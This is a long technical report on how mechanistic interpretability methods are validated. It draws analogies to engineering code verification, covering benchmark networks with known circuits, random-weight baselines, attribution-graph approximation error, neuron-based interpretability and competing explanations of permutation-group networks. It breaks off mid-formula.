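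Researchers have mostly used compiled networks for the more ambitious test of whether an automatic method can find the circuit. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC, which starts with the whole network and works back from the output, removing one connection at a time. If removing a connection changes the output by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC leaves it out.

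The measure used to score ACDC, AUROC, is roughly the probability that a connection from the true circuit ranks above one from outside it, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. When ACDC replaced each removed connection's values with those from another input, it scored 0.679 on the network that computes proportions and 0.200 on one that reverses a sequence. When it used zeros instead, it scored 1.000 on both.

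Miller and colleagues traced the difference to the answer key. Conmy and colleagues had listed the connections the network needs under zero ablation. One of these, the connection for token positions, doesn't matter under the other ablation. When Miller and colleagues changed the answer key to match the ablation, ACDC and two other methods recovered both circuits perfectly. Conmy and colleagues had in effect made the same mistake as an engineer who compares a computed midpoint value with an exact average.

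### Training a network around a circuit

Circuits are very easy to find in a compiled network because most of its weights are zero and each variable has its own part of the residual stream. Trained networks are much messier. In *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning*, Jakeman, Barba and colleagues (2025) advise people who use machine learning in physical simulations to test their code on idealised problems and to test the accuracy of their solutions on realistic benchmarks. In interpretability, compiled networks serve as the idealised problems, and researchers have built other networks to serve as something like the realistic benchmarks.

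Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, trained 86 small transformers to contain circuits specified in advance. Of these, 85 came from Tracr programs and one was a simplified version of the indirect-object circuit. The training rewards three things. First, the network must give the right outputs. Second, when the researchers swap in values from another input at a component that stands for a step of the program, the output must change as the program's output would under the same swap at that step. Third, when they swap values at a component outside the circuit, the output must not change. Without the third requirement, the network tended to do part of the computation outside the circuit.

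The resulting weights look much more like those of an ordinarily trained network. For one task, Gupta and colleagues measured how much the spread of weights in the compiled and InterpBench networks differed from the spread in an ordinarily trained one. On their measure, where 0 means identical, the compiled network scored 6.87 and the InterpBench network scored 0.16.

The added realism makes the known answers less certain. In the 16 networks that Gupta and colleagues studied most closely, replacing the values of a component outside the circuit with those from another input changed the output at most 9% of the time. Setting the values to zero, known as zero ablation, was more disruptive. In one network, doing this to a typical component outside the circuit changed the output 75% of the time. Gupta and colleagues concede that their circuits may not be entirely correct, but note that many researchers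 consider zero ablation unreliable.

They also replaced everything outside the circuit with averages at once, much as Wang and colleagues did in GPT-2. In their version of the network that computes proportions, which lie between 0 and 1, the circuit then came within 0.1 of the right answer only 29% of the time. So a circuit that researchers trained into a network can fail a faithfulness test. Either the network also relies on something else, or replacing so many values at once disrupts it. A low faithfulness score in GPT-2 has the same two explanations.

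### Which methods found the circuits

Gupta and colleagues ran five discovery methods on those 16 networks. ACDC and EAP-IG did best. EAP-IG is a version of edge attribution patching (EAP) that averages its gradient estimate over several steps. Plain EAP did worst, and a randomly chosen ACDC score was higher than a randomly chosen EAP score 91% of the time. Two versions of subnetwork probing, which learns a mask that switches off as much of the network as possible while preserving its behaviour, ranked in between.

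EAP's poor result may be due more to the benchmark than to the method. EAP relies on gradients, which were very small in these networks, possibly because Gupta and colleagues had trained them until they responded perfectly to every swap.

In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) reran all five methods on 15 InterpBench networks and one new network, and checked the benchmark for duplicates. Of 84 InterpBench networks, 48 had the same circuit as one of eight others, and one more was defective. Because of these duplicates, 86 networks provide far fewer than 86 separate tests. The duplication is perhaps not surprising, since many of the programs just apply a single function, such as a cube or a cosine, to each number.

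The table gives the median results. The last two columns are for circuits with no more connections than the true one. Precision is the share of the chosen connections that belong to the true circuit, and recall is the share of the true circuit that the method found.

| Method | AUROC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.979 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| EAP-IG | 0.975 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| EAP | 0.960 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
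| Subnetwork probing, by connection | 0.855 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Subnetwork probing, by component | 0.848 | 0.50 | 0.36 |

EAP does much better here than in the original evaluation, but the AUROC column makes all the methods look better than they are. The median true circuit contains only 5.7% of a network's connections, or 57 in a network with 1,000. A method with an AUROC of 0.95 would rank, on average, about 47 false connections above each true one, nearly as many as there are connections in the circuit. A method can therefore score 0.96 and still miss two fifths of the circuit. Tan and colleagues' own method, a neural network they trained on other known circuits, found 46% of the true connections.

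Their results also show that a circuit can reproduce a network's behaviour without being the correct one. Subnetwork probing by connection ranked second of the eight methods and variants they compared for preserving behaviour across a range of circuit sizes, but it found fewer than half of the true connections.

The contrast is even sharper in *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), where the method that did best on GPT-2 did worse than random on a network with a known circuit. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark scores methods by faithfulness on ordinary language models, and it also includes one network trained to contain a known indirect-object circuit. On GPT-2, the best method was exact patching of every connection. The average gap in faithfulness between its circuits and the full network was 0.02, compared with 0.75 for random circuits. On the network with the known circuit,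 the same method had an AUROC of 0.28, compared with 0.44 for random rankings and 0.81 for the best method, a version of EAP-IG.

Mueller and colleagues offer two possible reasons. They could run exact patching on only a few examples, and it measures connections one at a time, so it can miss how they work together. The network may also be unusual, and a single network is limited evidence. Still, the result is a reason not to treat faithfulness as a substitute for finding the right circuit.

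### Networks with nothing to find

Engineers can also run a beam code with no load. The right answer is zero everywhere, so any deflection must come from the code. The nearest equivalent in interpretability is to apply the usual analysis to a network with randomised weights, which has learned nothing.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using the standard analysis of the time, they found parts of its brain whose signals predicted the emotions in the photographs. They had made many comparisons without correcting for their number, so some were significant by chance.

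*Dead Salmons* does the same with BERT, a 2018 language model, after replacing all its learned weights with random ones. It takes 300 sentences from film reviews, records the network's internal values, and tests whether the main directions of variation in each layer correlate with whether the review is positive. Some of the correlations are significant at the 5% level, as expected by chance, since 200 such tests on pure noise would give about ten significant results. A standard statistical correction removes them. A simple probe also predicts the sentiment from the random network's values with some success. The harder cases, according to the paper, are effects that are well above chance but no larger than in a randomised network.

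Researchers have found problems of this kind with several methods. A saliency map is meant to highlight the parts of an image that matter most to a classifier's decision. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights of image classifiers, starting with the layers nearest the output, and compared the maps before and after. Maps from some methods, such as plain gradients, changed as they should, but those from others, such as guided backpropagation, still highlighted the object convincingly even though the classifier could no longer recognise anything.

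In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested sparse autoencoders in a similar way. Researchers often have a language model write a label for each dictionary entry, then score the label by how well it predicts which texts activate the entry. These scores did not distinguish trained transformers from random ones, so a high score can't be evidence that an autoencoder has found something the network learned.

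Circuit-finding methods do somewhat better on this test. Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC and two older methods on a small transformer that completes repeated sequences, and on copies whose weights they had reset. All three methods found circuits that matched the trained network much more closely than any they found in the reset copies. But the older methods still had some success on the reset copies with zero ablation, which suggests they are more prone to finding circuits that don't exist.

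One objection to all these tests is that a random network still carries information about its input. Suppose a network assigns each word a fixed random list of numbers and averages the lists for all the words in a film review. Reviews that contain "terrible" will be shifted in the direction of that word's numbers, and a probe trained on enough examples can learn to detect the shift. The information the probe detects is really there, but it came from the review, and the network passed it on without having learned anything. Similarly, a dictionary entry that responds to one particular word may accurately describe what happens inside a random transformer.

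This objection is correct, and it explains why a method can succeed on a random network without being broken. But the usual claims remain unsupported, because the same success on a trained network is little evidence of what training added.

A random network therefore works better as a baseline than as a test whose correct answer is zero. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a probe is 85% accurate on a trained network and 75% accurate on a random one, where guessing would give 50%. Only 10 of the 35 points above chance are evidence of learning. *Dead Salmons* reports that this kind of comparison eliminates some false discoveries in probing and substantially shrinks many other effects. It also suggests milder controls, such as randomising a single block of the network or using a partly trained copy. These help separate what one layer contributes from what the input words or the architecture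 already supply.

### From a test network to GPT-2

Engineers learn more from a known-answer test than interpretability researchers do. Theory predicts that the central-difference code will converge at order 2, so a lower order on fine grids means something is wrong. If the code passes, it will run the same instructions on the real problem. No theory predicts what AUROC a correct version of ACDC should achieve on an InterpBench network, so a disappointing score could come from a bug, a weakness in the method, or a network that doesn't quite use its intended circuit. Researchers can calculate exactly what a patch should do in a compiled network, so compiled networks are better for finding bugs.

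Good scores are also hard to generalize to other networks. The InterpBench networks are tiny and each performs a single task, while a language model uses the same components for many tasks. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes a wider concern that results from synthetic benchmarks may not hold in naturally trained transformers. Gupta and colleagues argue that InterpBench can still rule methods out, because a method that fails on such simple networks won't work on large ones. That is a plausible rule of thumb, but EAP may have failed on InterpBench only because of how the researchers trained the networks.

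Even if ACDC worked as well on GPT-2 as in Tan and colleagues' tests, about 29 of every 100 connections it chose would be wrong, and it would miss 44% of the true circuit. Nothing would show which connections were wrong, so any particular circuit would remain uncertain. These figures also depend on knowing the size of the true circuit, which researchers don't know for GPT-2.

Most of these benchmarks also test only whether a method finds the right connections, not whether a researcher has correctly described what each part does. Wang and colleagues gave this kind of description when they called some heads "name movers". *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) builds on InterpBench to test explanations as well, and describes itself as the first benchmark for AI agents that explain circuits.

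Researchers can use random networks to check a finding in GPT-2 directly. If the same search found an equally faithful indirect-object circuit after they scrambled the weights, they would have good reason to discard the original. If it didn't, they could conclude that the circuit depends on something GPT-2 learned, but more than one explanation might still fit.

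## Approximation error in meshes and attribution graphs

Engineers have no exact answer to a real problem, so they estimate a code's numerical error by comparing its results at different mesh resolutions. Anthropic's *attribution graphs*, which trace how a language model arrives at a particular word, also rely on an approximation. Researchers can easily measure the size of the approximation error, but it is much harder to estimate how much that error distorts the explanation.

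### Estimating the error without the answer

Engineers can estimate numerical error before a calculation, from the algorithm and the problem alone, or afterwards, using the computed results. According to Oberkampf and colleagues, only the second kind of estimate is useful in practice for complicated nonlinear equations. Richardson extrapolation, a standard example of the second kind, combines results from meshes of different fineness.

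Let *u*₁ be the result on a mesh with spacing *h*, and *u*₂ the result on a coarser mesh with spacing *rh*. If the error is roughly proportional to *h*ᵖ, then

*u*₁ ≈ *u* + *Ch*ᵖ and *u*₂ ≈ *u* + *Cr*ᵖ*h*ᵖ,

where *u* is the exact answer and *C* is an unknown constant. Subtracting one from the other eliminates *u* and shows that the error of the finer result, *Ch*ᵖ, is about (*u*₂ − *u*₁)/(*r*ᵖ − 1). Taking that error away from *u*₁ gives

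*u* ≈ *u*₁ + (*u*₁ − *u*₂)/(*r*ᵖ − 1).

The stretched-string code, which has order 2, gave a midpoint value of 1.01295, then 1.00322 when the spacing was halved. The formula gives 1.00322 − 0.00973/3, or about 0.99998, without using the exact answer. The exact answer is 1, so the error in this estimate is less than a hundredth of the finer run's. The same formula gave the 0.2 cm error for the wing.

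The estimate depends on *p* being the order at which the error is actually falling, which engineers can check with a third mesh. At a spacing of 1/32 the string code gives 1.00080, so the two successive changes are 0.00973 and 0.00242. The base-2 logarithm of their ratio gives an observed order of 2.01. Jakeman and colleagues list reasons the expected order may not appear, such as a shock, a singularity or a mesh that is still too coarse. If the error were falling at order 1, an engineer who assumed order 2 would underestimate the error by a factor of three. Engineers also have to refine the meshes consistently and keep other errors small. For example, many solvers approach the solution by repeated correction, and one that stops too early can leave an error larger than the difference between the meshes' results.

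Even when all of this holds, the estimate covers only the error that a finer mesh would remove. The string code with the mistyped constant gives 1.0029 and then 0.9933. Its observed order is 2, as it should be, but Richardson extrapolation gives 0.9901, which is wrong by almost 1%. The method estimates what the code would produce on an infinitely fine mesh, whether or not the code is correct.

### Building a network that is easier to read

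*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic's researchers build attribution graphs. They start by training a *transcoder*, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input instead of reproducing its own input. A transcoder can therefore replace the MLP's computation as well as describe the result. Most of its units, called features, are inactive on any one token, and many respond to something a person can name, such as the word "digital".

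In the *cross-layer* version, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs at that layer and every later one. The predicted MLP output at layer *ℓ* is

*ŷ*(*ℓ*) = Σ *W*(*k*→*ℓ*) *a*(*k*), summed over layers *k* from 1 to *ℓ*,

where *a*(*k*) is the list of feature activations at layer *k* and *W*(*k*→*ℓ*) holds the learned weights from those features to layer *ℓ*. Training minimises the squared difference between *ŷ* and the real MLP output, plus a penalty that keeps most features at zero.

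Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024. The research model's largest transcoder had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of 11.5%. Haiku's largest had 30 million features, with 235 active, and an error of 21.7%.

Replacing every MLP with the transcoder produces the replacement model. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's in 50% of cases. This figure understates overall agreement, because the test included only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, which excludes the easy ones. But errors also accumulate, since each layer of the replacement model receives slightly wrong input from earlier layers.

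To explain an output, the researchers therefore correct the replacement model for a single prompt. They run the original network, record the difference between each MLP output and the transcoder's estimate at each token, and add that difference back as a constant. They also freeze some scaling factors and the attention patterns, which determine how much each head reads from each position. The resulting *local* replacement model produces exactly the same output as the original. The corrections guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the two models work the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a curve at one point and drifts away from it elsewhere.

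### Reading a graph and its error nodes

An attribution graph is a map of the local replacement model on one prompt. Its nodes are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the possible outputs and the corrections, called *error nodes*. An edge from node *s* to node *t* has strength *a*ₛ*w*ₛₜ, where *a*ₛ is the activation of *s* and *w*ₛₜ is the weight connecting them. Because the researchers have frozen every other nonlinearity, the total input to a feature is the sum of its incoming edges.

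One graph shows how the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" activate features that promote the letters D, A and G in the right positions, and these activate features for saying "DAG". "National" has little influence in the graph. The researchers think it affects the output mainly by directing attention, which the graph doesn't explain.

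An error node holds whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce at one layer and token. It sends edges to later nodes but receives none, so a path traced backwards ends there. When Haiku refused a malware request written in scrambled letters, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. The transcoder had seen few prompts like this, and unusual prompts are often the ones safety researchers most want to understand.

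Error nodes have an advantage over mesh estimates because interpretability researchers can record the real MLP output and calculate the discrepancy exactly. To measure how much of the graph depends on this discrepancy, Ameisen and colleagues use a *completeness score*, the share of the important nodes' input that doesn't come from error nodes, and a *replacement score*, the share of influence on the output that they can trace back to the prompt.

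The replacement score falls quickly as paths get longer. If 80% of the input is accounted for at every step, 64% remains after two steps and 51% after three. In one example, a graph built with the cross-layer transcoder had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. A graph built for the same prompt with a separate transcoder for each layer had a similar completeness score, 0.78, but a replacement score of 0.37. Cross-layer features shorten the paths because one feature can replace a series of features, one at each layer.

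The more convenient cross-layer graph may be less accurate. For a prompt about Copenhagen and Denmark, the layer-by-layer graph contained a chain of seven steps in which Copenhagen features activated one another. The cross-layer graph reduced this chain to features in the first layer. If the original network strengthens the signal step by step, the cross-layer graph is wrong about the mechanism, and neither score would reflect the error.

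Frozen attention creates a larger gap of the same kind. Suppose a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches "Aunt" again, so that induction heads predict "Sally". Haiku's attribution graph contains edges from the first "Sally" to the output but does not explain why the network attended to that token. When Haiku answers "B" to a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer to the letter "B" without showing how the network identified 1945 as correct. The missing steps don't appear as error nodes because the method takes the attention patterns as given. A graph could in principle have a perfect completeness score and still leave out the whole explanation, much as the string code with the mistyped constant passes the convergence check.

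### Pruning

A full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so the researchers remove the nodes and edges with the least influence on the output. They add up influence along every path. If *A* is the matrix of edge strengths, scaled so that each node's inputs add up to 1, the total influence is *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + …, where *Aᵏ* covers paths of *k* edges. They then keep nodes in order of influence, starting with the highest, until these account for a chosen share of the total, usually 80%.

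Pruning typically keeps about 10% of the nodes and one in 500 edges, and lowers completeness by about 20%. A pruned node's contribution counts as error. The scores below are for another acronym prompt.

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Ameisen and colleagues say their cut-offs are arbitrary, chosen by hand to keep graphs readable. In their case studies, they use simplified diagrams that leave out more, including features they consider necessary but boring. They did not measure how much of the behaviour these diagrams account for.

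### Checking the graph on the original network

Because the replacement model may reach its outputs differently from the original network, the researchers test graphs by changing feature activations in the original. In one case study, the graph for how Haiku adds 36 and 59 contains one path for the last digit of the sum and others for its approximate size. When the researchers reversed the sign of the features for a number ending in 6, Haiku answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same, but the last digit changed as if the network had added 9 to 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for 9 should have produced 92, but Haiku answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the exact digits. The experiment is better evidence that the paths are separate than it is for any precise account of what each one computes.

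Some of the agreement in these experiments is also automatic. With attention frozen, the direct effect of one feature on another is a fixed linear quantity, so an intervention is almost bound to confirm it, and only the indirect effects are a real test. The researchers usually changed several features at once, chose the range of layers that produced the largest effect, and often had to push features to negative values because setting them to zero did too little. They call the resulting validation very coarse.

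They also ran broader tests that did not depend on a hand-picked explanation. Across 20 prompts, they removed each feature in turn and compared its effect on later features with the influence calculated from the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72, so the graph is a fairly good guide to which effects are larger, though not to their exact size. In another test, they made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original model. One layer later, the two responses pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction), but the normalised squared error was already about 0.4. The differences grew with each further layer, much more in the size of the effects than in their direction.

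Neuronpedia, an interpretability website, reports that researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and Goodfire, have collaborated to replicate and extend the method. This is useful evidence that others can carry it out, but a replicated graph can contain the same approximation error as the original.

### What would count as a finer mesh

Researchers can make attribution graphs and similar estimates more detailed in several ways, of which pruning less is the most like refining a mesh. As researchers keep more nodes, the pruned graph approaches the full graph. They have usually computed the full graph already, so they can measure the pruning error directly and don't need Richardson extrapolation. But the full graph still describes the local replacement model, so pruning less does not reduce the difference between that model and the original.

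Gradient-based methods have another obvious setting, the number of steps. EAP-IG averages gradients at several steps between two inputs, and more steps make the average more accurate. In an invented example, two components *a* and *b* both copy an input *s*, and the network outputs *ab*. The normal input is 1 and the altered input is 0. Patching *a* alone changes the output from 1 to 0, an effect of 1. The gradient with respect to *a* is *b*, which equals *s*. Averaging this gradient over five steps, at *s* = 1/5, 2/5 and so on up to 1, gives 0.6, and ten steps give 0.55. The average converges at order 1, so Richardson extrapolation gives 0.55 + (0.55 − 0.60) = 0.5.

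That is exactly the value for infinitely many steps, and half the effect of patching *a*. The averaged gradient divides the credit between the two components, whereas patching shows that the output vanishes if either one is missing. More steps therefore remove the error in the average but not the difference between the average and the patching result, so in engineering terms the method converges to the solution of a different problem.

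Enlarging the dictionary is the most important case and the least like refining a mesh. As Ameisen and colleagues added features, reconstruction error fell and the replacement model agreed with the original more often. But its responses to interventions became clearly less faithful in size and showed signs of becoming slightly less faithful in direction. Even a transcoder with no reconstruction error on its training data might compute its outputs differently from the original model and fail on other prompts.

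The features themselves also become more specialised as the dictionary grows. The researchers wrote 12 prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, but found none. Engineers can compute the same quantity, such as the deflection at the midpoint, on successively finer meshes. In a larger dictionary, a feature for saying "during" may split into several narrower ones, so the researchers don't have one quantity whose successive values they could extrapolate.

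Jakeman and colleagues find similar difficulties with machine-learning models of physical systems. Theorists have derived convergence rates for some kinds of model, such as Gaussian processes and polynomial expansions, but not for most neural networks. There is also no general rule for how much to widen or deepen a network as its training data grow. Training can settle on different, imperfect solutions, so the error may stop falling even when the network has room to improve. Richardson extrapolation needs the error to shrink regularly, but two trained networks may differ because of the sample of data or the random starting point.

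They advise running convergence tests anyway, reporting the results, and adding other checks. Developers should retrain on different samples of data and with different random seeds, and measure the error on independent data at the size they intend to use. They should also generate artificial data from a randomly chosen model of the same kind and see whether training recovers its known parameters or predictions. These checks would also suit transcoders, though that is this report's suggestion. Researchers could build a transcoder with random but known features, use it to generate data, and train a second transcoder on that data to see which features it finds. Poor recovery would be a serious warning, but good recovery would not prove that features found in Haiku are real, since Haiku may not be built from such features at all. Retraining would show how much a graph depends on chance, which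 also affects gradient-based circuit discovery.

### Doing without the replacement model

In October 2026, Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, proposed avoiding the problem by studying the network's own neurons. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that researchers turned to learned dictionaries because they had misread early evidence that neurons mix unrelated concepts. The best-known example was a neuron in an image classifier that responded to both cats and the fronts of cars. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata now thinks the neuron was detecting a V shape common to both.

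Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. After changes to the classifier's architecture, but not its size or training data, 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, up from almost none. For language models, the evidence comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. Cammarata treats each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimates that roughly 90% have one main job, but acknowledges that the figure depends on the activation threshold and on what counts as one job.

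The technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), followed in November. It studied a larger Qwen model with a mixture-of-experts design, in which each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the chosen experts to zero increased the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote a short description of what each neuron does. With the description, another model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also simulate strong activations well enough to undo 73% of the repairable damage caused by removing the neuron.

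Studying neurons directly eliminates the transcoder's reconstruction error and is a better counterpart to mesh refinement. Researchers still approximate the network when they ignore weak activations, but the approximation approaches the original network as they keep more of them and matches it exactly when they keep them all. Enlarging a transcoder's dictionary doesn't guarantee this. The descriptions are a separate source of error. Random text is an easy comparison because a rough label can separate most passages about Colorado from random ones. The simulation also left 27% of the repairable damage unexplained.

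The sparsity figure has drawn the most detailed criticism. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) points out that the measurement left out an expert that processes every token. With that expert included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, not 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together lowered the required share to 12%. inneratom-ai then measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to stay within the same 2.9% increase in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. From the smallest to the largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

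A graph with 286,000 nodes for each token is too large for anyone to read. But that is the number of neurons needed to preserve the model's predictions in general, and explaining one answer may take far fewer. inneratom-ai credits researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI research laboratory, with showing in 2025 that neuron circuits can be both sparse and faithful. Ameisen and colleagues had found that transcoders clearly outperformed neurons in their own tests, but they applied a single activation cut-off throughout the network, while Tigges and colleagues kept the strongest activations in each layer. Neither comparison shows which approach more accurately explains the same behaviour in the same model.

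Other researchers doubt that the findings change much. The news report on Cammarata's essay, drawing on *MIT Technology Review*, quotes several of them. Chris Potts of Stanford considers the essay little more than a hunch, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the work interesting but doesn't think it changes the overall picture in a major way. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the workings of leading models. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) expects at least some of the techniques to transfer to companies' private models, but notes that outsiders can't check. Cammarata accepts that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. inneratom-ai has not yet tested the 90% estimate, but plans to do so with a labelling study.

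## Two rival explanations of one kind of network

Nobody can yet say whether neurons or learned dictionaries give the more accurate account of a large language model. A dispute about much smaller networks is easier to judge. Two teams trained networks with a single hidden layer to combine permutations, studied their internals, and published different explanations of how the networks do it. Both teams could test every possible input, and mathematicians have understood the task for over a century. Even so, most of the evidence for each explanation also fitted the other.

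### Six ways to order three objects

A small version of the task has three objects in a row, A, B and C, and six ways of rearranging them. Each rearrangement takes its name from the order it produces from ABC. BAC swaps the first two objects, CBA swaps the first and last, and ABC changes nothing. Doing CBA and then BAC turns ABC into CBA and then into BCA. Doing them in the opposite order gives CAB. The six rearrangements, or permutations, form a *group*, which means, roughly, that combining any two gives another of the six, one of them changes nothing, and each has an inverse that undoes it.

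ABC and BAC, which both leave C in last place, form a smaller group called a subgroup. It divides the six permutations into equal batches, called *cosets*, by which letter comes last. ABC and BAC end in C, ACB and CAB end in B, and BCA and CBA end in A. The subgroup also has a second set of cosets, which sorts the permutations by where C goes.

A *matrix representation* gives each permutation a matrix, so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the permutations. For example, BAC gets the matrix with rows (0 1 0), (1 0 0), (0 0 1), and CBA gets (0 0 1), (0 1 0), (1 0 0). The first matrix times the second is (0 1 0), (0 0 1), (1 0 0), which is the matrix for BCA. These matrices are larger than they need to be, because none of them changes a column of three equal numbers. Removing that redundancy leaves 2×2 matrices, which rotate and reflect an equilateral triangle so that its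 corners move as the three places do. Mathematicians call the 2×2 version *irreducible* because it doesn't break down any further. An even simpler irreducible representation, the sign, gives +1 to permutations made with an even number of swaps and −1 to those made with an odd number.

### Multiplying matrices or sorting into cosets

The most studied networks combine permutations of five objects, so there are 120 permutations and 14,400 possible input pairs. A network turns each of its two input permutations into a list of 128 numbers, adds the lists, and sets negative sums to zero, an operation called ReLU. It then scores each of the 120 possible answers with a weighted sum of the results.

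Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, explain this as matrix multiplication. The network looks up the matrices *ρ*(*a*) and *ρ*(*b*) for its inputs and multiplies them to get *ρ*(*ab*). It scores each candidate *c* by the trace of *ρ*(*ab*)*ρ*(*c*⁻¹), where *c*⁻¹ is the inverse of *c* and the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If *c* = *ab*, the product is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. With the 3×3 matrices above, the right answer scores 3 and the wrong ones score 1 or 0.

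They offered four kinds of evidence from one main network. Two irreducible representations, the sign representation and the four-dimensional standard representation, accounted for 84.8% of the variance in the network's scores. The same two accounted for almost everything in the weights that read in the permutations. The researchers could also recover *ρ*(*ab*) from the hidden layer almost exactly. Removing the standard representation's *ρ*(*ab*) from the hidden layer raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, while removing what the explanation treats as noise did not raise it.

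Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, noticed that most hidden neurons give each input permutation one of only a few values, and that permutations in the same coset get the same value. Their explanation is easiest to see with three objects. One neuron helps to test whether object A ends up last. The neuron gives the first permutation a number based on where that permutation puts A, and the second a number based on which place it moves to the end. The table shows the sums of these two numbers.

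| | Second moves first place to the end (−1) | Second moves middle place to the end (0) | Second leaves the end alone (+1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First puts A first (+1) | 0 | +1 | +2 |
| First puts A in the middle (0) | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| First puts A last (−1) | −2 | −1 | 0 |

The sum is zero exactly when A ends up last. The neuron passes on only positive sums, so a second neuron with the signs reversed handles the negative ones. If either fires, the network favours answers in which A is not last. Nine such tests, one for each pairing of object and place, identify the answer.

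Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on five objects and 100 on six. Over 99% of the neurons concentrated to some degree on the cosets of a subgroup, and most did so almost perfectly. When the researchers removed the neurons that didn't, accuracy stayed the same in 126 of the 128 five-object networks.

### Why the evidence fitted both

Stander and colleagues argue that most of the evidence for matrix multiplication fits the coset explanation equally well. In the three-object case, one can score a candidate by counting the places where it matches the right order. The score is 3 for the right answer, 1 for an answer one swap away, and 0 for the rest. These scores equal the traces of the 3×3 matrices, so one can't tell from them whether a network multiplied matrices or counted shared cosets. Stander and colleagues prove a looser link, a correlation, for the larger groups.

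They found no evidence of matrix multiplication, except for the sign. Recovering *ρ*(*ab*) from the hidden layer doesn't show whether the network multiplies matrices. The scores are weighted sums of the hidden neurons, so if the scores follow the trace, the hidden layer must contain *ρ*(*ab*) in some form, however the network computed it.

To confirm their explanation, Stander and colleagues altered their networks in several ways and got the results they expected. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, repeated the experiments on networks that add numbers on a 53-hour clock. Because 53 is prime, the group's only subgroups are itself and the one containing only zero, so these networks cannot be using the coset method. The table gives average accuracy over 128 networks of each kind.

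| Change to the network | Permutations (Stander and colleagues) | 53-hour clock (Wu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the weights for the two inputs | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one input's numbers | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse both signs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise averaging +1 | 88% | 49.8% |
| Add noise averaging −1 | 98% | 83.2% |

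Every change has an effect in the same direction in both columns. The experiments could have counted against the coset explanation, but they support it only weakly.

The two teams also examined different trained networks, though this is unlikely to explain their disagreement. Stander and colleagues write that the earlier paper "studied the exact same model and setting", and they did copy its architecture and its 40% share of pairs for training, but they trained their own networks. Chughtai and colleagues had found that the representations a network learns vary from one training run to the next, so each team could have been right about its own networks. But Wu and colleagues then trained 100 more and found both patterns in all of them.

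### One triangle, two descriptions

Both teams had correctly described the same kind of neuron, and Wu and colleagues found a structure that connects their accounts. In the three-object case, if the triangle is tilted so that its corners are at heights +1, 0 and −1, the neuron's number for the first permutation is the height of the corner to which A's corner moves. The number depends only on where A's corner moves, so it is the same for every permutation in a coset. The height is also a weighted sum of the entries in the permutation's 2×2 matrix, as the representation account requires.

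With five objects and the standard representation, the triangle becomes five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four dimensions. Wu and colleagues prove that a neuron's response to one input fits both earlier descriptions exactly when it has this form. They also explain how the neurons work together, which neither earlier paper had done. For inputs *x* and *y*, a group of neurons gives the answer *z* the score

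−Σ *b*ᵀ*ρ*(*x*⁻¹*zy*⁻¹)*b*′ · ReLU[*a*ᵀ(*b* − *b*′)],

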